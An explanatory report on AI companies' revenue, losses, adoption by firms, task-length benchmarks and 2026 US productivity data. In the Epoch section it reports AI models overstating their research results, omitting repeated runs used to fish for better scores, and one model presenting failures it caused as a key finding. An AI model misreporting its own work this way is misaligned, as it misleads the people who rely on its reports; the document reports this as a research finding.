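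Coding brings in a large share of Anthropic's revenue, but the exact share is uncertain. According to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, passed a revenue run rate of $2.5 billion in February 2026, when the whole company's was about $14 billion. Coding's full share must be higher, because many programmers use Claude through other companies' tools. In 2025 two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue. Some investors guess that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, coding tools that also offer rival models, according to 程 (2026) in *Anthropic招股书，全招了* ("Anthropic's prospectus confesses everything").

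Anthropic now depends less on any one customer. No customer provided more than 10% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though the top five still provided about a quarter. Customers who were breaking its terms provided another 5 to 7%, or roughly $2 billion, so Anthropic would lose revenue by enforcing those terms. Some outside experts think many of these customers were training their own models on Claude's answers to copy it.

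OpenAI has a much larger consumer business. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, and Huxiu reports that the number of paying users passed 100 million in early December. Advertising has a run rate of about $3 billion, 6% of the company's total. But businesses now provide more than half of OpenAI's revenue, according to its president, Greg Brockman.

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's own records to study ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations. The amount of text it produced rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organisations that already had it in June 2025, the amount rose about fourfold, so existing and new customers each accounted for roughly half of the growth. The most common uses were writing, communication and pulling information together, and early-career workers sent many more messages than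 senior ones.

These records are more reliable than workers' memories, but OpenAI employs or paid all five researchers, and the data leave out staff who use personal accounts or another company's AI. The amount of text produced is a poor guide to revenue when prices are falling. Anthropic estimates that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026.

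### Small beside the economy

Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined third-quarter revenue is $27 billion, or $108 billion at an annual rate. That is about 0.34% of US national output, which is about $32 trillion a year. Their latest run rates total $131 billion a year, or 0.41% of output.

This comparison shows only scale, because many of the customers are abroad and other companies sell AI too. A sale to a business also doesn't necessarily add to national output. If a bank spends $1 million on Claude and produces the same as before, the AI company's contribution to output rises, the bank's falls by the same amount, and the total doesn't change.

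AI revenue looks larger when compared with a single industry. Carollo and colleagues find that companies producing AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's gross output, which is its total sales before subtracting what it buys from others. They also report that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because sellers have added AI features. The companies selling that software, rather than the AI labs, would record most of the extra revenue from higher prices.

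Americans earn about $13 trillion a year in wages and salaries. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that AI could automate a quarter of their work. If that is right, employers pay about $3.25 trillion a year for work that AI could do, and $108 billion is 3.3% of that.

AI's share of the work may differ from 3.3%, because it depends on how much AI costs compared with a person. If AI costs a tenth as much, the same revenue would pay for a third of the work. If it costs half as much, that falls to less than 7%. Low revenue can therefore mean that AI is doing little or that it is very cheap. For large companies, it is a small expense so far. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but Fried reports that these payments made up less than 0.1% of those customers' total spending in the third quarter.

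### Faster than Google or the iPhone

Anthropic has grown much faster than earlier technology businesses did at the same size. The table shows each one's growth from roughly $5 billion of annual revenue to $35 billion or more.

| Business | Starting revenue ($ billion) | Later revenue ($ billion) | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 6.1 in 2005 | 37.9 in 2011 | 6 years |
| Amazon's cloud business | 4.6 in 2014 | 35.0 in 2019 | 5 years |
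| Apple's iPhone | 6.7 in fiscal 2008 | 47.1 in fiscal 2011 | 3 years |
| Anthropic | 4.6 in 2025 | 35.3 in the year to September 2026 | 9 months |

Inflation makes the newer company's figures look better, but not nearly enough to explain the difference. A better objection is that Anthropic is the fastest-growing AI seller, so its growth is a poor guide to the typical seller's. OpenAI has also grown quickly, though less quickly than Anthropic, with revenue rising from $13.1 billion in 2025 to an annualised $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

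The earlier businesses were also financially stronger at this size. Google made an operating profit of about $2 billion in 2005, whereas Anthropic made an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025. Customers who pay by use can also leave quickly. At the end of September, Anthropic had contracts for $13.8 billion of future revenue, less than its revenue in the previous three months. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported in June that some business customers were already worried about their AI bills.

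### Paper losses and operating losses

Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, three times its revenue. About $94 billion of the loss was an accounting charge (AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026)).

The charge arose mainly because Anthropic had borrowed money through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a company worth $100 billion borrows $1 billion on a note that converts into 1% of its shares. If the company's value rises to $500 billion, that 1% is worth $5 billion. Accounting rules can require the company to record the extra $4 billion as a loss, even though it has paid out no money. Existing shareholders do bear a cost, because the shares they must give up are now worth more, but the loss is unrelated to whether the company's products make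 money.

Investors on the other side record a gain. Amazon's second-quarter profit included a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mostly from its investment in Anthropic. That gain and the $94 billion that Anthropic recorded reflect changes in share values, so they don't measure the profit from selling AI or the cost of providing it.

The operating result leaves these changes out. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, its only profitable quarter of the past seven, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). It then lost $567 million in the third quarter, after $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, it would have made about $1.4 billion. Anthropic's preferred measure also leaves out employees' pay in shares, which raises the profit to about $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue. Leaving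 out share pay is harder to justify, because without it the company would have to pay staff more cash.

OpenAI is much further from profit. Its operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, or $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the second quarter. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) ("OpenAI's quarterly revenue soars nearly 50% to $10 billion, but losses are still growing") notes that this excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay. Some other reports include that pay and put the loss at $13.5 billion.

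### The cost of serving users and the cost of training

AI companies use computing power to do research, train new models and run finished models for customers. Carollo and colleagues describe the research as mostly small experiments, whose successful results go into one very large training run. The cost of running models rises with use, but a training run costs the same however many people use the model.

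Suppose an AI company has $10 billion of revenue, spends $4 billion on serving customers and $8 billion on research and training, and loses $2 billion. If revenue and serving costs double while research and training spending stays the same, it makes a profit of $4 billion. Optimists expect AI companies to become profitable in this way. That won't happen if each new model costs much more to train than the last, or if competition forces prices down towards the cost of serving.

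Anthropic's published computing bill combines research, training and serving customers, so Sacra warns that nobody can work out the company's profit on serving customers from the bill alone. The bill does give a rough minimum for the margin over computing costs. If all $9.9 billion of the third-quarter bill had gone on serving customers, 42% of revenue would have been left before other costs, such as sales fees and support. Some of the bill paid for research and training, so the true margin was higher.

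But a company can't simply stop training and collect that margin. According to Forlini's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, OpenAI's revenue is flat partly because customers were disappointed with one new model, GPT-6.2. If customers switch this readily, research and training are closer to a regular running cost than to a one-time investment.

### What users gain beyond what they pay

Roughly nine in ten of ChatGPT's weekly users pay nothing, so revenue leaves out most of what users gain. In 2025 the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that generative AI had given Americans about $97 billion of consumer surplus in 2024. Their survey asked adults how much money they would need to give it up for a month. The economists multiplied the average among users, $98, by 12 months and about 82 million users.

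They put the leading AI companies' US revenue from generative AI that year at only about $7 billion. It is plausible that users gain more than the companies earn, since Nordhaus also found that buyers get most of the value of an innovation, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the survey. People usually demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. A few very high answers can also dominate an average. If nine people ask for $20 to give up AI and one asks for $800, the average is $98, about five times what most of them asked for. People who use ChatGPT at work may also have counted gains that go to their employers.

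The time AI saves gives a rough estimate of its value at work. Workers' reports to Bick and colleagues in early 2026 imply that AI saves 2.2% of American work hours. At average wages, that time is worth about $290 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined annualised sales worldwide. But workers may waste some of the time they save or, like the programmers METR studied, overestimate it. If they overstate their savings threefold, the time is worth about $97 billion, slightly less than the two companies' sales.

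## Why AI's abilities run ahead of its revenue

Low prices explain part of the gap between what AI can do and what its sellers earn, but they don't explain why most firms report little gain from using it. One possible reason is that firms haven't yet reorganised their work around AI. Another is that AI is worse at real jobs than its test results suggest. A third is that AI speeds up some steps of a job while slower steps still hold up the rest.

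More than one of these explanations can be true, but they lead to different forecasts. If slow reorganisation is the main obstacle, gains should keep growing even if AI models never improve again. If AI lacks important abilities, firms will have to wait for better models. If the remaining steps are the obstacle, even much better models may add little until someone speeds those steps up.

### Widespread but shallow use

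Researchers at the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond and at Duke University surveyed 734 senior finance executives at American firms, mostly in late 2025. Most of the firms had invested in AI that year, according to the Atlanta Fed's *How might AI change the workplace* (2026). But Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues call this use "widespread but shallow" in *AI, productivity, and work*. Subscriptions, services and training made up 65% of AI spending at smaller firms and 54% at firms with more than 500 employees. Firms spent much less on hardware or on writing software in-house.

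The median firm had 118 employees and expected to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026, according to the *AI Survey Appendix*. A firm with both figures would spend about $300 per employee over the year, or $25 a month. A firm redesigning its work around AI would probably spend far more.

The survey measured AI's effect on output per worker in two ways. Executives reported the gain directly. They also reported how much AI had changed their revenue and employment, and the researchers used those answers to calculate an implied gain. For example, if AI raised a firm's revenue by 1% and cut its staff by 0.5%, the implied gain is about 1.5%.

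| AI's effect on output per worker | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executives' direct estimate | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Implied by revenue and employment | 0.6% | 1.8% |

Baslandze and colleagues think executives see better quality and progress towards later sales, neither of which shows up in revenue yet. That is plausible, but executives may also overestimate the gain, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

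Only about 18% of firms in the Census Bureau survey behind Allen's figures had adopted AI by the end of 2025. Carollo and colleagues conclude that most American firms use AI not very intensively or not at all.

The economist Jason Furman sorts firms into three groups, as 冯 reports. Some have become less productive for now, because they hired people to work out how to use AI and haven't yet succeeded. Most have not adopted it on any scale. Perhaps 10% have learned to use it well and gained a lot. If productivity rises 10% at those firms, falls 2% at another 15%, and stays the same at the rest, overall productivity rises by only 0.7%, assuming all firms are the same size.

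Furman expects the other firms to catch up, and thinks they could gain a lot even if models stopped improving. The differences between firms support this view. Nearly all firms can rent the same models, so the models alone can't explain why some gain much more than others. However, Furman's 10% is a rough guess, and the successful firms may simply do more of the work AI is good at, such as programming.

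The Fed survey gives less support to the idea that a large payoff is already on its way, because most firms have invested too little to produce one. The productivity J-curve depends on firms investing heavily in things that statisticians miss, and $300 per employee is not much, though it leaves out the time staff spend learning. Extra capital per worker explains only about 15% of the gains that executives attribute to AI, whereas extra information technology alone explained nearly half of the speed-up in productivity in the late 1990s.

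Messer (2026) argues in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* that the gains won't appear until companies stop using AI to cut costs and start building new things with it. The survey suggests that many have already started. Executives linked their gains mainly to better products and reaching more customers, although large firms did more cost-cutting than small ones.

### What a week-long task means

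Test results are a poor guide to AI's usefulness if the tests are easier than real work. The best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. To calculate it, METR's researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave AI models the same tasks. They then estimated how a model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer.

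For example, a model that completes 80% of four-hour tasks and 50% of 40-hour tasks has a 50% time horizon of 40 hours. The model may finish such tasks much faster, and the figure doesn't mean that it could do someone's job for a week.

AI models' time horizons, meaning the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take a person, have grown very quickly. *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, gives a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. A year later, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

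Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people for sharing METR's chart as if it showed that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. The chart's 50% success rate is too low for most employers, and errors add up over a long project. A model with an 80% chance of completing each of a project's five tasks will finish the whole project without help only about a third of the time.

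*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks, some of which required judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

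Records from inside AI companies show a much shorter horizon. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of their research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The best models had a similar success rate on METR's tasks that were more than ten times as long. At OpenAI, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to customers.

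*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that, at an 80% success rate, task lengths based on METR's measure are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The exact multiples are uncertain because Naam inferred the METR figures from a different index of AI ability. OpenAI's staff may also give agents unusually difficult or vague tasks. But real requests are often vague, so the internal figures are probably a better guide to what a company can get from AI. They are also improving fast, from a success rate of only 23% in March on tasks of two to four hours.

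### Inventing a training method and working at Epoch

Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether AI can do research that requires a new idea. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips and asked them to invent a better way to train a model. The goal was to match the improvement from a method that people had recently invented, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper describing that method.

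On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. It also slowed training, and Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for that. Fable 5's method didn't help.

Both models' reports made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can raise the best score by chance. Suppose a new method is no better than the old one on average, but its scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will typically score about 1.5 points above the old method's average. Fable 5 described its repeat runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. A company that used such research would have to pay someone to check it.

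The test covered only one invention, and it compared the models' work with a successful, published human method. Many human researchers with the same budget would also have failed to invent something as good. But newer models whose training data probably included the paper still didn't match its results, so a shortage of ideas was not the only problem.

Epoch also tried AI on its staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the standards Epoch would apply to an employee. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the newest models also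 fell short of the employee standard.

Hong and colleagues think this helps explain why AI's economic effects lag behind its test scores. Suppose a task takes an employee ten hours. An AI draft that takes three hours to check and four to fix saves three hours, while one reliable enough to use unchecked saves all ten. The last improvements in quality can therefore be worth more than all the earlier ones. Epoch has already reached that point with basic charts, which Fable 5.1 usually gets right on the first attempt.

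AI can still save time on work it can't finish alone. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a program for training models, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This was a pilot study, and its task was easy to check by timing the program.

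In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended work. Developers can train a model by rewarding it whenever a computer confirms its answer is right, but this is much harder when people disagree about what a good answer is. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 fit this pattern, because a computer can check a proof.

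AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers rejected. METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step forward on verifiable tasks but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

Two failed papers and one failed invention show that there is a gap between AI's performance on open-ended work and its scores in mathematics and programming. Tests of open-ended work are still too new and too small to show whether the gap is growing. But much of what companies pay skilled people for is open-ended, so the gap is a good reason to expect less revenue than those scores suggest.

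### If AI were as good as a worker, wouldn't firms hire it?

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argued in *Thoughts on AI progress* (2025) that people blame slow adoption to avoid admitting that AI lacks important abilities. If models were as capable as office workers, Patel reasoned, companies would take them on faster than they hire people, because a model can read a company's files in minutes and an employer who has tested one copy knows what the next will be like. Companies hire people all the time, even though it is slower and riskier.

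AI sales support Patel's view. Companies bought coding agents very quickly once the agents worked well, even though programming teams also had habits and old systems to change. If reorganisation were the only obstacle, AI would have spread slowly there too.

One explanation is that employers get more from a worker than ability. A doctor holds a licence, an accountant can sign off accounts, and an employee who makes a serious mistake can lose their job. Companies also design their management, contracts and training for human workers. Even if a model had an accountant's knowledge, someone would still have to take responsibility for its work.

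Another reply is that AI can be very capable without being a substitute for a worker. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) says the newest models "almost" match most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but points out that most jobs also involve dealing with other people or the physical world. If that assessment is right, we would expect companies to use AI for parts of employees' work rather than to replace whole employees.

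Patel's argument works well against the claim that today's models already match human workers. It explains less well why firms gain so little from the abilities models do have. The variation Furman describes suggests that many firms could gain more from today's AI.

### When the remaining steps set the pace

An AI that is excellent at half of a job may still not make the job much faster. Economists call this the weak-link argument. Charles Jones of Stanford, who has done much to develop it, asked in a talk for the Hoover Institution's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* whether such bottlenecks will sharply limit growth over the next two decades.

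Suppose a bank takes 20 weeks to launch a new kind of loan. Programming and paperwork take ten weeks, and legal review, a customer trial and managers' approval take the other ten. If AI makes the programming and paperwork ten times faster, the launch takes 11 weeks. Speeding up those steps further can save at most one more week, because even if they were instant, the launch would still take ten weeks, half the original time.

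In general, the new total time, as a fraction of the old, is:

share of the work AI can't do + (share it can do ÷ how many times faster it does it)

| Share of the work AI can do | Overall speed-up if AI does it 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if AI does it instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 75% | 3.1 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
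| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Most of the possible gain in speed comes from automating the last part of the work. If AI does its share instantly, automating the first half only makes the whole job twice as fast, while going from 90% to 99% raises the speed-up from 10 times to 100 times. Weak links, the tasks AI can't yet do, can therefore explain why gains are small today without implying that they will stay small.

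AI companies are a useful case because their staff presumably use AI as intensively as anyone. Newsroom America reports METR's estimate that AI may have doubled the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Doubling the pace is a very large gain for a company, but the formula gives the same result if AI does only half of the work instantly.

The calculation treats the slow steps as fixed, which is too pessimistic over several years. The bank could use the money it saves on programming to hire more lawyers. People can also do the remaining steps better when they have more time for them, as the newsletter Import AI notes in discussing "o-ring automation". The name comes from the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 theory that one bad part can ruin a whole product, as a faulty rubber seal, called an O-ring, destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

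Suppose a product needs five steps and each has a 90% chance of going right. All five go right 59% of the time. If AI makes two of the steps perfect, that figure rises to 73%. If the staff also use their spare time to raise the other three steps to 95%, it rises to 86%.

Weak links can also make human work more valuable. Ilian Mihov, whom 冯 interviewed, gives the example of radiologists. AI can now read X-rays and other scans, and Mihov says hospitals need more radiologists because each one can handle many more scans with AI's help. Some people had predicted that AI would leave radiologists without work.

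Some weak links lie outside the firm that uses AI. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues use this example to illustrate their wider view that AI will keep improving quickly and will transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on the technology. They disagree both with people who expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles and with people who treat existing institutions as fixed. They also ask whether drug regulators could safely accept more testing by computer simulation.

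This makes their view harder to refute than a simple forecast of slow change, because institutions might reform quickly or hardly at all. But they are right to focus on institutional reform. If drug trials still take as long in 2030 as they do now, better models alone won't bring many new drugs to patients sooner.

### Can AI shorten its own delay?

Unlike electric motors, which couldn't redesign a factory, AI can do some of the work that firms need to finish before they profit from it. Much of that work is programming, such as replacing old software and connecting databases. If agents can do it cheaply, firms may not take decades to adapt to AI the way they did to electricity and computers.

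Two large rewrites in 2026 support this idea. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes translating Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs that Anthropic owns, into Rust. One engineer supervising Claude moved its 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), by Engineer's Codex, reports that GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of new code. One engineer did most of the work, with support from a team, and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

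GitHub's AI bill was about $120,000. If the work would have taken six engineers 18 months without AI, at $250,000 a year each, it would have cost $2.25 million. Even after adding wages to the AI bill, GitHub probably still saved a lot. Many firms keep outdated software because replacing it is expensive, and cheaper rewrites could remove that obstacle.

But these were favourable cases. Engineers replacing an old program can check the new one by running the same tests on both. The people doing the work were experts in the software. And nobody who used Bun or Copilot had to change how they worked, so these projects were more like attaching an electric motor to a factory's old shafts than redesigning the factory.

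In May 2026, AI as Normal Technology questioned Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system for $916, and argued for independent evaluation of such claims.

Most firms must do more than rewrite software to adopt AI. Suppose an insurer needs 24 months to let AI decide claims. Connecting the AI to its records takes ten months. Getting regulators' approval, settling who pays for mistakes, running a trial and reorganising the staff take the other 14. If agents cut the ten months to one, the project still takes 15 months. That is a large saving, more than a third, but the weak-link formula applies to adoption too, because the other 14 months of work limit how much time agents can save.

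Liability can also reduce the savings after the project is finished. If the AI wrongly refuses a claim, the customer will sue the insurer, which may have little chance of recovering the money from the AI company. So the insurer may keep employees to check every decision, which is the work it bought the AI to avoid.

Trust takes time because showing that serious errors are rare requires a large sample. Suppose the insurer will accept no more than one serious error per 1,000 decisions. To be 95% confident that the AI meets this standard, the insurer needs to see about 3,000 decisions without a serious error. Properly examining them at 50 a week would take more than a year. A new version of the model may make different mistakes, so the insurer might have to repeat part of the trial.

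Skipping this stage can be dangerous. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, describes a tool that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it sometimes flagged cases the doctor already suspected.

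AI can help with some of this work by preparing documents for regulators, training staff or checking another model's decisions for errors. But it can't give itself legal permission, and a manager still has to decide which jobs to change and persuade people to accept the changes. Those decisions can be slow even when everyone has the information they need.

New firms can avoid part of the delay because they have no old systems or departments to reorganise. Import AI predicts that faster firms with fewer workers will emerge even if AI improves only at engineering. Similarly, new stores raised productivity in American retailing in the 1990s. But a new insurer built around AI would still need a licence, and customers would have little reason to trust it until it had handled a lot of claims.

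## AI in the productivity statistics of 2026

American labour productivity has grown faster in the 2020s than in the 2010s, but economists disagree about whether AI is one of the reasons. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*).

In the third quarter of 2026 alone, US labour productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6%, with output up 3.7% and hours worked up 0.1% (Times of Oman, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026). The table lists these figures beside the longer averages.

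| Period | Growth in US labour productivity (% a year) |
|---|---|
| 2007–2019 | 1.5 |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2 |
| 2025, compared with 2024 | 2.1 |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1 |
| Third quarter of 2026, annual rate | 3.6 |

Revisions can change these figures substantially. BLS first estimated productivity growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.4%, then raised the estimate to 2.1%. In March 2026, BLS lowered its estimates of hours worked for every quarter from spring 2024 to summer 2025 and left output unchanged. This helped raise average annual productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%, which is 0.7 percentage points above the average for the previous business cycle, up from 0.5 before the revision.

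Figures for single quarters are even less reliable. In the last quarter of 2025, nonfarm business productivity rose at an annual rate of 1.8%, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*, a trade-press copy of the official release. But Productivity Lab's *Q1 2026* gives 5.4% for non-financial corporations, which it says make up about 65% of the economy. Together these figures imply that productivity in the remaining businesses fell at a rate of about 5%, which is hard to believe. Greenspan's staff found a similar puzzle in the 1990s.

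Workers have received only part of the gain. Inflation-adjusted hourly pay rose 1.0% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, about half as fast as productivity. Labour's share of output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

### Brynjolfsson's "harvest phase"

Erik Brynjolfsson, who helped develop the productivity J-curve, argued in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that AI's payoff had become visible. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) summarises his argument. Revised figures showed that American employers added 181,000 jobs in 2025, rather than the 584,000 first reported, while output kept growing at a healthy pace. They had added 1.46 million jobs in 2024. Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity had therefore risen about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade, and concluded that the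 economy was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase".

The official figure for 2025 was lower, at 2.1%, or 2.5% measured from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. When Brynjolfsson wrote, forecasters expected national output to have grown at a 3.7% rate in the last quarter of 2025. BLS later reported output growth of only 1.5% for nonfarm businesses.

A larger problem is that the cause of fast growth can't be identified from the growth figures alone. The J-curve also doesn't fit 2025 neatly, because firms were probably still increasing their hidden investment in AI very quickly, which should have held down measured productivity growth. Any gain visible in 2025 would have had to outweigh this effect or come from older investments, such as the machine learning of the 2010s.

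Brynjolfsson was more cautious than the headlines and wanted several more periods of sustained growth before calling it a trend. He also found that many firms still made minimal use of AI, while a small group had automated whole processes with agents. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins of large companies outside the seven biggest technology firms.

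Jason Furman's view has shifted with the data. Alex Imas reports in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that in March, when the latest figures showed productivity up 2.8% in a year, Furman came to agree with Brynjolfsson that AI was contributing. By November annual growth had slowed to 2.1%, and in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* Furman (2026) called the signs of a productivity gain from AI "debatable and not large".

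Productivity has grown 2.2% a year instead of 1.5% for almost seven years, which has left it nearly 5% higher than it would otherwise be. Furman roughly estimates that AI has added half a percentage point in total to productivity since 2019. Even if that is right, AI explains only about a tenth of the difference.

### The comparison with the mid-1990s

A May 2026 brief from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco suggests that it may be too early to judge AI's effect on productivity (described in Bove, 2026, *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient*). Labour productivity has grown well in recent years, while total factor productivity has barely grown since a surge after the pandemic. The same gap opened in the mid-1990s, when labour productivity growth sped up first and the full benefits of the internet took several more years to appear. If the pattern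 repeats, the researchers wrote, the United States may be in the early stages of an AI boom "that will only become clear in retrospect."

A change in the trend of productivity growth takes years to recognise. Suppose annual growth typically varies by about one percentage point around its trend for reasons unrelated to technology. If the trend rises from 1.5% to 2.2%, the increase is smaller than an ordinary year's fluctuation. An economist would need about eight years of data to be reasonably sure that the higher average was not luck, and revisions to the data could still change the conclusion.

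But the resemblance to the 1990s can't show that a boom is coming. Total factor productivity would also grow slowly if firms had spent a lot of money on a disappointing technology.

Mary Daly, the president of the San Francisco Fed, uses the same history to argue for looking below the national figures. In *The AI Moment?*, Daly (2026) recalls that the bank's staff visited businesses in the 1990s and found managers redesigning whole processes around computers. She sees less of this with AI so far. Some lenders, for example, use it to check documents and review finished loan applications but leave the rest of the process unchanged. Daly compares this to the first stage of factory electrification.

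### More output or fewer hours?

The economist Philip Luck makes the most detailed case against an AI boom in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, which he wrote in July 2026 for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Luck starts from the same acceleration as the optimists do in labour productivity, which grew about 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown 2.4% a year since 2022.

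Output per hour can rise faster because output grows faster or because hours grow more slowly. In the technology boom of 1995–2000, output grew about 5% a year, well above its usual 3%, and productivity rose with it. Since 2022, output has grown at roughly its earlier pace, but annual growth in hours has slowed by about 1.3 percentage points, which accounts for almost all of the gain in productivity growth.

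Luck thinks this looks more like the recovery after the 2008 financial crisis, when productivity rose because firms were slow to hire. It also looks different from the early years of the personal computer. From 1987 to 1995, output grew about 3% a year and productivity about 1.5%, so hours worked were rising, whereas Luck finds that hours are now falling.

AI could still be reducing hours if firms are using it to produce the same amount with fewer people. Luck replies that capital has also grown more slowly than before, which would be odd if firms were investing heavily in labour-saving technology. That reply is less convincing for AI than it would be for robots, because a firm that uses AI through a subscription needs little equipment of its own. The J-curve theory also holds that the capital figures omit the most important investments.

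The comparison with the 1990s also depends on how many people are available to work. If immigration restrictions limit the growth of the workforce, hours worked will grow slowly whatever is causing productivity to rise.

### Adjusting for how hard people work

Luck next cites the San Francisco Fed's measure of utilisation-adjusted total factor productivity, which tries to remove the effect of using the same workers and equipment more intensively. If a restaurant's cooks serve 30 meals an hour on a quiet night and 50 on a busy one, their output per hour is two-thirds higher with the same kitchen and recipes. Without the adjustment, an economist could mistake a rise in demand for better technology.

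Over the four quarters to the start of 2026, the adjusted measure grew 0.07%, while labour productivity grew about 2.5%. That is strong evidence against a broad improvement in how efficiently firms used their labour and capital that year. AI could still have raised output per hour by giving workers more equipment, a gain this measure excludes. Revisions could also change a single year's figure substantially.

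### Workers kept on after the pandemic

Luck attributes the slowdown in hours to labour hoarding rather than AI. Firms hoard labour when they keep more workers than they currently need because they expect to need them later. He argues that many firms did this in 2020 and 2021, and that the rebound they expected came slowly.

Suppose a firm needs 95 workers but keeps 100. Over the next few years five people leave, and the firm doesn't replace them. Its output stays the same, so output per worker rises 5.3% with no new technology. It stops rising once the surplus workers are gone.

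To test this, Luck compared industries and found that growth in hours slowed most from 2022 in those that had kept the most surplus labour through 2021. Luck then tried six measures of each industry's exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None predicted where growth in hours slowed or where productivity growth sped up. In a regression that included both labour hoarding and AI exposure, only hoarding predicted the slowdown in hours.

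Some of the link with hoarding could be an artifact of measurement error. If statisticians overstated an industry's hours in 2021, that industry would seem to have hoarded workers that year and shed them afterwards, even if it did neither. The null results for AI don't have this problem.

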